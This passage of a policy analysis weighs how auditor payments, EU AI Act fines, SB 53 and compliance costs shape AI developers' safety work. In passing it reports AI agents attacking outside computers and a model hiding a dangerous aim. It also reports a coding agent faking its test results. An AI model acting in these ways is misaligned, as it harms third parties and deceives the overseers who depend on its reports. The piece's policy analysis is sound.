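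This depends on the government finding out what the auditor missed. If it discovered only half the failures, a careless auditor would keep $600,000 on average and make more profit than a careful one. To make care more profitable at this level of payment, the government would have to discover more than five sixths of the failures. Raising the payment to $5 million would lower that threshold to a fifth, because the auditor would have more to lose.

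The government will often learn that the auditor missed something when an AI agent attacks a stranger's computers, but it may not learn until much too late when a model hides a dangerous aim for years. Bova and colleagues accept that their scheme needs a government able to monitor AI companies itself. They also warn that very generous payments can lead auditors to slow developers down even where speed is worth the risk.

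### Have the rules changed what developers do?

The European fines have been available for only four months, so it is too early to expect much evidence from them. Developers also don't publish comparable safety budgets from year to year, so outsiders can't tell whether spending rose when the rules took effect.

Many developers had already adopted some of the required practices. The *International AI Safety Report* counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, when most such efforts were voluntary. A law that makes these companies publish a framework may change little at first, but it could later stop a company from abandoning the practice when competition gets tougher.

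One case suggests the rules had limited influence inside OpenAI. Duball cites a New York Times report that the company ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. SB 53 was in force by then, and the European duties had applied since August 2025, although the Commission couldn't yet impose fines. OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it cited its own safety standards.

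Regulators can use European privacy law to delay the release of an AI product. In June 2023, Google postponed the European launch of its Bard chatbot after Ireland's data protection regulator said the company hadn't provided enough information. Google launched Bard in Europe a month later with more privacy controls. The delay affected only one region, and engineers knew how to fix the problem. If a regulator found signs of deception in a model, the delay might be much longer, because there may be no known fix.

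The accord's deadlines will soon offer another test, but a weak one, because OpenAI and Anthropic already have safety teams and could meet the first deadline by renaming one. An increase in the number of people who test models, or a release that a company delayed because of its auditor's findings, would be much better evidence.

### Compliance work and new research

Even if the rules increase spending, much of it may go to compliance. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data among the duties of all general-purpose developers. Lawyers and engineers have to do this work, but it doesn't help anyone learn how to align a more capable model.

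Suppose a developer spends $20 million a year on compliance: $8 million on legal work and documents, $7 million on running known tests and $5 million on security. The tests and security may well prevent accidents, so at least $12 million is useful safety spending. But none of the $20 million pays for new alignment research. If ten senior safety researchers also spend a fifth of their time on reports, the company loses the work of two researchers, which is hard to replace.

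Compliance can also lead to research. A required test might show that a coding agent fakes its results, as Codex did. If the developer can't release the agent until the faking stops, it has a strong reason to find out why it happens. But a rule that only requires the developer to report the problem lets it release the agent without a fix.

Like negligence law, the European requirement for state-of-the-art testing gives developers little reason to invent a better test, because doing so might only raise the standard they all have to meet. Public grants for research on testing would complement the rule, since developers would have to use every new method.

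### Do fixed costs favour large developers?

Rules with high fixed costs are hardest on small companies. A $20 million compliance bill would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, but 4% for a company with $500 million in revenue and 20% for one with $100 million. Such a rule could protect the leading developers from new competitors while hardly affecting their choices.

The European fine has a similar effect. €15 million is more than 3% of turnover for any company whose turnover is below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined up to 15% of it, although the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

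Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting small developers or giving them lighter duties, as SB 53 does for those with less than $500 million of revenue. Anthropic's proposal would cover only companies that earn more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development, and only their models that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Anthropic would benefit from a rule that also restrained its largest rivals, but under these thresholds it would have to bear the cost of complying while most start-ups wouldn't.

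Exempting small companies leaves a gap if one of them can build a dangerous model. Building one becomes easier as algorithms improve, because a company can reach the same capability with less compute. A regulator could close the gap by testing for dangerous capabilities regardless of company size and using fees on large companies to pay for small companies' tests.
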